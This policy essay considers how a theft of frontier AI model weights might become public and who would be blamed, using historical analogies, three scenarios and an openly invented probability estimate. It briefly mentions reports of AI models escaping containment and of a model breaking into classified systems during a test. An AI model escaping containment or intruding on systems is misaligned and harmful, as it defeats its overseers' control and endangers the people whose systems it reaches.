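Ordinary data breaches affect far more people than a stolen cyberweapon does, but their victims seldom punish the company. In a 2015 RAND survey of American adults, only 11 per cent of those who had received a breach notice said they had stopped dealing with the firm responsible. Equifax, a credit-rating company, disclosed in September 2017 that hackers had taken the records of about 147 million people. Its chief executive left within three weeks, and in 2019 it agreed to pay at least $575 million. The company survived easily, partly because its main customers are banks and the people in its files can't take their records elsewhere.

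Voters may be equally forgiving, though there is less evidence. In 2012 hackers stole 3.6 million Social Security numbers from South Carolina's tax department. Its director resigned, but the governor, Nikki Haley, comfortably won re-election two years later even though her opponent had campaigned on the breach. One election cannot show how much voters cared, but the result is consistent with the studies of breach fatigue. In both cases an executive or official faced consequences for the lapse long before customers or voters could respond.

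### Dread and dismissals

Nuclear lapses caused alarm even without victims because Americans had feared nuclear weapons since 1945, so nobody had to explain why six misplaced warheads mattered. The Shadow Brokers leak was harder to grasp, since few people could have said what a hacking tool does until hospitals started turning patients away. Public worry about AI is now high, but it is mostly about jobs, data centres and misuse, and people don't associate a file of weights with any particular disaster. A theft would probably frighten people more in 2026 than it would have in 2023, but still much less than a missing bomb.

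The government also owned the weapons and the laboratories. Gates could dismiss the heads of the Air Force, and the Energy Department could replace a contractor. No official has such authority over a private AI lab. Congress can summon its chief executive and agencies can cancel its contracts, but only the board or the owners can dismiss the chief executive. Equifax's board did so quickly under pressure from investors and Congress, but a board controlled by a lab's founder might not.

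The Los Alamos affair weakens the prediction that a foreign thief would draw blame away from the lab. Everyone knew from the start that China was the suspect, yet Congress spent much of its effort on the Energy Department. The Republicans who controlled Congress had an obvious motive, because the department was part of a Democratic president's administration. An AI lab belongs to neither party, so members of Congress would gain less from attacking it, unless the public saw it as the president's friend or enemy.

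## How a theft of frontier weights might play out

On 4 December 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that security assessments put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3 on RAND's scale, too low to stop skilled hackers working for a government (Mehta, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*). Anthropic disputed the assessments because RAND had made them without seeing the company's internal systems (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). But in its August risk report, Anthropic had called sophisticated insiders, and states using unknown software flaws, "out of scope" for its current safeguards, and said that no other frontier developer did better.

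A theft is therefore a realistic possibility, and it could become public in several ways. Three imagined cases cover most of them: a newspaper reports that a state copied a model months earlier, somebody posts the weights online, and police arrest an employee. The table gives guesses about how six groups would behave, based mainly on what they said and did in 2025 and 2026.

| Group | State theft | Weights online | Arrest |
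|---|---|---|---|
| The company | Plays it down, stresses the attacker's skill | Admits it, disputes the danger | Takes credit for catching the suspect |
| Rival labs | Say little, check their own systems | Want the copies removed | Say little, screen their own staff |
| Security agencies | Silent at first, may accuse later | Warn about misuse | Push it, through the charges |
| Critics of China | Push hard | Push if Chinese firms use the model | Push if the suspect has links to China |
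| Safety campaigners | Push, and blame the lab's haste | Push hardest | Mostly uninterested |
| Open-weight advocates | Warn against new limits on open models | Play it down | Mostly silent |

### A newspaper reports a theft by a state

Suppose Chinese hackers copy a model in March, the lab notices in April and tells the government, and a newspaper gets the story in October.

On the first day, reporters would cover both the theft and the six months of silence about it. The company would probably emphasise the hackers' skill and its work with the authorities. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI already calls protecting its technology a "matter of national importance". OpenAI's board includes Paul Nakasone, a retired general who once ran the NSA, and a former deputy director of the CIA advises Anthropic. They could vouch for their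 companies, though critics might soon ask what they had known.

The agencies would probably not comment. The NSA declined to comment in June when a reporter asked about a senator's claim that Anthropic's Mythos model had broken into classified systems during a test, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026). Agencies do speak publicly when they want a policy, as they did in September when they accused Chinese firms of distillation.

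Critics of China could adapt the plan in the Just Security article on distillation, which proposed export restrictions on the Chinese companies, then an emergency order that could cut off their access to American cloud computing, and finally full blocking sanctions. Beijing would object. Martindale (2026) reported in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* that in September Beijing threatened "countermeasures" if Washington tried to constrain Chinese models. The Just Security article described restrictions on critical minerals as the most serious way Beijing could retaliate.

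These critics wouldn't necessarily take the lab's side. After Anthropic disclosed that Chinese state-sponsored hackers had used Claude, Will Hild, head of the conservative advocacy group Consumers' Research, blamed the company, even though it had caught and reported the hackers. Hild, who already disliked Anthropic, said it should spend less time on "woke AI models" and more on protecting consumers from China, according to the Washington Examiner's *State-sponsored Chinese hackers used American AI technology to carry out cybercrimes*.

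Congress would probably summon the lab's chief executive within a month. Safety campaigners would argue that the theft had destroyed the labs' main justification for moving fast. Harjas (2026) already makes this argument in *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China*. American labs say they must stay ahead of China, but if China can steal a lab's weights, the lab's research also advances China. Harjas therefore concludes that the labs shouldn't push the frontier until they can keep state hackers out. Richards and Arrington (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes a Strategic Asset*, call for independent oversight, arguing that governments now see these models as national assets.

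If the victim were Anthropic, the six months of silence might also be a legal problem. The company listed its shares in November 2026, so the securities rules on material incidents now apply to it, and it could hardly call the loss of its best model immaterial. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company warned investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". If the attorney general postponed disclosure, the company would be protected, but reporters would then ask why the government had wanted silence.

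After a year there might be sanctions and perhaps new security rules, but outsiders would probably still not know what the thief had done with the model. As in the COVID-19 origin dispute, evidence in China could stay out of reach while each party settled on its own version of events. The public would mostly have lost interest, except briefly whenever a Chinese company released an unusually good model.

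### The weights appear online

Anyone with enough computing power could confirm a public leak without an intelligence agency's help, by running the files and comparing the answers with the original model's. The company would have to admit the leak and could only dispute how dangerous it was. It would send takedown notices, which would have as little effect as Meta's did in 2023.

The LLaMA leak faded from public attention partly because the model had modest capabilities. If a model like Mythos leaked, reporters could quote Senator Mark Warner, who told a hearing in June that it "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. That month the US government also ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using its latest models, and the company switched them off for all customers to comply. A leak would give people worldwide access to technology the government had tried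 to keep from foreign nationals.

Open-weight advocates could answer by citing the more than 100 cybersecurity experts and executives who had asked the government to withdraw that order. The group wrote that the Mythos models were "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting software flaws, and that taking them away from defenders was dangerous. The same argument would make a leak sound less alarming. It is a fair point about hacking, but it leaves out other abilities, such as helping with biological weapons.

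During the first month, most people would not be able to run a frontier model at home, so access would depend on who was willing to host it. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of published weights if officials apply them at the right chokepoints, and companies that rent out computing power would be an obvious target. Rival labs would want the copies removed, since a free frontier model would take their customers too. If Chinese firms began building products on the model, critics of China would want the copies removed too. CBS News had already reported to American audiences, in *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* (2026), researchers' view that open-weight models were helping China to catch up.

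A year later, the leaked model would probably be ordinary. If open models are three to six months behind the best closed ones, as in the estimate Perrigo cites, anyone could by then legally download an equally capable model. The lab would therefore be most at risk of lasting blame in the first six months, because after that its lawyers could argue that a criminal didn't need the leaked copy.

### Police arrest an employee

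An arrest would give the public a named suspect, a photograph and a list of charges. Prosecutors would publicize the case, and the company would present the arrest as proof that its precautions worked.

The lab could point to many precautions. By Constantin's account, OpenAI has put turnstiles and "tented spaces" in its offices, and Anthropic has recruited from intelligence agencies for jobs that involve watching its own staff. Anthropic also told investors that people using false identities had applied to work there, and that states or competitors might pressure employees after they joined.

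Reporters would then ask how one employee could get at the weights. Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had cut the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights, but did not say how many remained. The number might come out in court documents.

By the end of the month, people would be arguing about the suspect's background and motives. If the employee had family in China, critics of China would treat the arrest as part of a pattern, although Wen Ho Lee's case shows how easily investigators can fix on the wrong person. Safety campaigners would have little to say unless the employee had taken the weights to expose poor security, in which case some might defend the suspect.

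The trial might not have started after a year, since nearly two years passed between the charges against former Google engineer Linwei Ding and his conviction. Court dates would briefly revive attention and could hurt the company, because a defence lawyer would have good reason to show the jury how carelessly it had guarded the files.

### Company as victim, company as culprit

In all three cases, somebody outside the company's management has committed a crime against it. In the containment failures of 2026, the intruder was the company's own model. In its August post on its security, Anthropic treated the two differently. It described the escapes as "a failure of operational security" and a problem with the models' behaviour, but listed the theft of weights among the "usual risks" a company faces. In February it had presented itself convincingly as a victim. It accused Chinese labs of illicitly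 taking Claude's capabilities and called this a threat to national security (Starks, 2026, *Anthropic accuses Chinese labs of trying to illicitly take Claude’s capabilities*).

The distinction isn't absolute. Even after the escapes, Anthropic partly blamed an outside firm's testing environment, where someone had mistakenly left internet access open. But Anthropic could not say anyone had attacked it.

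News of a theft would also compete with many similar stories, and a casual reader would see little difference between them. Three researchers in India broke into OpenAI with the help of its rival's model, according to CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026). Rao's *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT* (2026) notes that *The Wall Street Journal* called it the latest in a series of breaches. Earlier in the year, hackers had stolen and auctioned private data from Mercor, a company that supplies training data to both labs. The information taken in that wave of attacks might be worth billions of dollars, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN 71*, but the story never became widely known.

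The phrase "AI model escapes" readily suggests a film plot. The day after OpenAI's admission in July, the headline of Baeza Garcia (2026), *Researchers and policymakers worry about AI models breaking containment*, used "breaking containment", a phrase that could have come from a film about a virus or a monster. Focus groups run by Engagious reacted similarly, with comparisons that included *I, Robot* and *Maximum Overdrive*, in which machines turn on people. They also mentioned *Mission: Impossible*, so a good spy story might catch on too, although a theft carried out over a network would give a film-maker very little to show.

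The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that sorts AI news into "incidents" and less serious "hazards", and a theft with no known victims could be labeled a hazard. An AI-generated note in OECD's *Anthropic Raises AI Misalignment and Cybersecurity Risk in Latest Model Report* (2026) applied that label because no harm had happened yet.

The evidence is mixed. In 1999, the suspected theft of warhead designs was still holding attention after three months, while most of the Engagious participants had not heard of the July escape. More Americans also fear people misusing AI than fear agents acting alone. Other things being equal, a theft still seems likely to hold attention less well than an escape, but a few facts about the lab's conduct could easily outweigh the difference.

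### What would turn the blame on the lab

Proof that a lab ignored specific warnings would do the most damage. General warnings are already on record. Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official, told the *Financial Times* that "we have been warning about this for years", and Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, said the labs should "be required to do a lot more". A lab could survive warnings like these, because experts always want more security. A memo in which a manager rejected a particular fix to keep a release on schedule would be much harder to explain, after the emails that embarrassed OpenAI in September.

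The motive would be easy to believe, because Rosen's remedies slow down research. They include isolating systems from outside networks and restricting what employees can see. Anthropic wrote in its safety roadmap in May that early discussions had left it sceptical that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. By October it had built prototypes and was planning to run some models in isolated environments. It had also temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. A prosecutor would cite the May statement, and the company would point to the reassigned engineers in its defence.

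Concealment could have a similar effect, as a recent lapse suggests. In April 2026 an outside tip led Anthropic to discover that a few contractors had used a stolen credential to reach models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview. The route had been open for several weeks. Anthropic closed it the same day, but the public learned of it in August, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Nobody had taken any weights, and the delay caused little trouble. The AI commentator thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, praised the company for revealing alarming things it did not have to disclose, assuming it wasn't leaving out the worst.

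Four months of silence about stolen weights would look very different, particularly from Anthropic. Unlike California's law, the policy framework that Anthropic (2026) published in June would count the unauthorised removal of weights as a critical safety incident even if nobody got hurt. Having asked for this definition, the company could not easily say that a theft was too minor to mention.

Later harm would give the story victims, but only if someone could connect that harm to the theft, which would be difficult. Just Security pointed out in an article on AI and cyber defence that Anthropic could stop the Chinese state-sponsored hackers who used Claude because the model was running on its own servers. Thieves running their own copy would leave the lab no record of what they did with it. Investigators would have to seize the thieves' computers, find an informant or recognise the model from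 its characteristic outputs. Even a proven link might not turn public anger on the lab, since the NSA escaped most of the anger over WannaCry, which used an exploit stolen from the agency.

### A worked estimate

A rough calculation can show which step matters most. It starts when a state secretly copies a model, and it needs three chances:

- the lab or the government detects the theft;
- the public learns of it within a year, if someone has detected it;
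- the story still gets regular national coverage after a month, once it is public.

Nobody has data for any of these chances, so the numbers here are invented. Suppose they are 60, 30 and 30 per cent. Then 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.054, so about 5 per cent of thefts, or roughly one in 19, would become a lasting story. The table changes one chance at a time and keeps the other two fixed.

| Chance that changes | If it is low | If it is high |
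|---|---|---|
| Detection (60%) | 30% gives 2.7% | 90% gives 8.1% |
| Disclosure within a year (30%) | 10% gives 1.8% | 80% gives 14.4% |
| Attention beyond a month (30%) | 10% gives 1.8% | 60% gives 10.8% |

Doubling any of the three chances doubles the result, so the one that could realistically vary most matters most. That is disclosure, which could be very unlikely if a private lab and the government both preferred silence, and quite likely if a listed company had to file a report with the regulator. Attention comes next, because it depends on whether reporters find ignored warnings. Better detection alone would raise the result less, because a lab can detect a theft and say nothing.

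Multiplying the chances in this way hides the fact that silence affects two of them at once. Suppose that a cover-up halves the chance of disclosure, to 15 per cent, but doubles the chance of lasting attention, to 60 per cent, because reporters now have a lie to write about. The result is 0.6 × 0.15 × 0.6, which is 5.4 per cent again. A scandal is just as likely as before, and any that follows will be worse. Concealment makes a scandal less likely only if it reduces the chance of disclosure by a larger factor than it raises the chance of attention. Executives who are confident of keeping a secret may believe that it will.

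If the weights are posted online, detection and disclosure are almost certain, so the estimate depends only on attention. With the same 30 per cent chance of lasting attention, a public leak would be more than five times as likely as a secret theft to become a lasting story. An arrest is also public from the start, but a lower chance, perhaps 10 per cent, seems right unless the trial exposes failures at the lab.

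The answer ranges from 0.3 per cent with all three chances at their low values to 43 per cent with all three at their high values, so these results shouldn't be treated as a forecast.

### Signs in the first weeks

The story would probably be fading if the company's first account held up and nobody added to it. Other signs would be coverage that stayed in the technology pages, experts who agreed that the model was unremarkable, and senators who sent a letter but scheduled no hearing. One quiet week would be weak evidence that the story was over, because five days passed in July between Hugging Face's report and OpenAI's admission.

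The story would be more likely to last if new facts came from people the company doesn't control. The most important would be a document or a former employee contradicting the company's first statement. A subpoena, a shareholder lawsuit or a second lab admitting a theft would each give reporters another event to cover. OpenAI's disclosure in July led Anthropic to search its own records and find three incidents, so one admitted theft could well lead to the discovery of others. The laboratory escapes that stayed in the news also involved an organised group with a grievance, such as the trade unions in Birmingham. For a stolen model, that group might be the AI lab's own staff.

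If the headlines had moved on to sanctions, chip exports, foreign-born researchers or a ban on open models by the second week, public debate would be shifting away from the theft. Open letters are a useful sign of this. *AISN #78* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes one letter after the July escapes that defended open-weight models and another that called for control over the pace of AI development. A lab's executives would presumably rather discuss either subject than their own security.

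A scandal could still last despite a quarrel of this kind, since OpenAI's troubles continued through the argument over open models. An early accusation against China wouldn't settle the matter either, as the Los Alamos affair showed. The committees' choice of witnesses would be more revealing.
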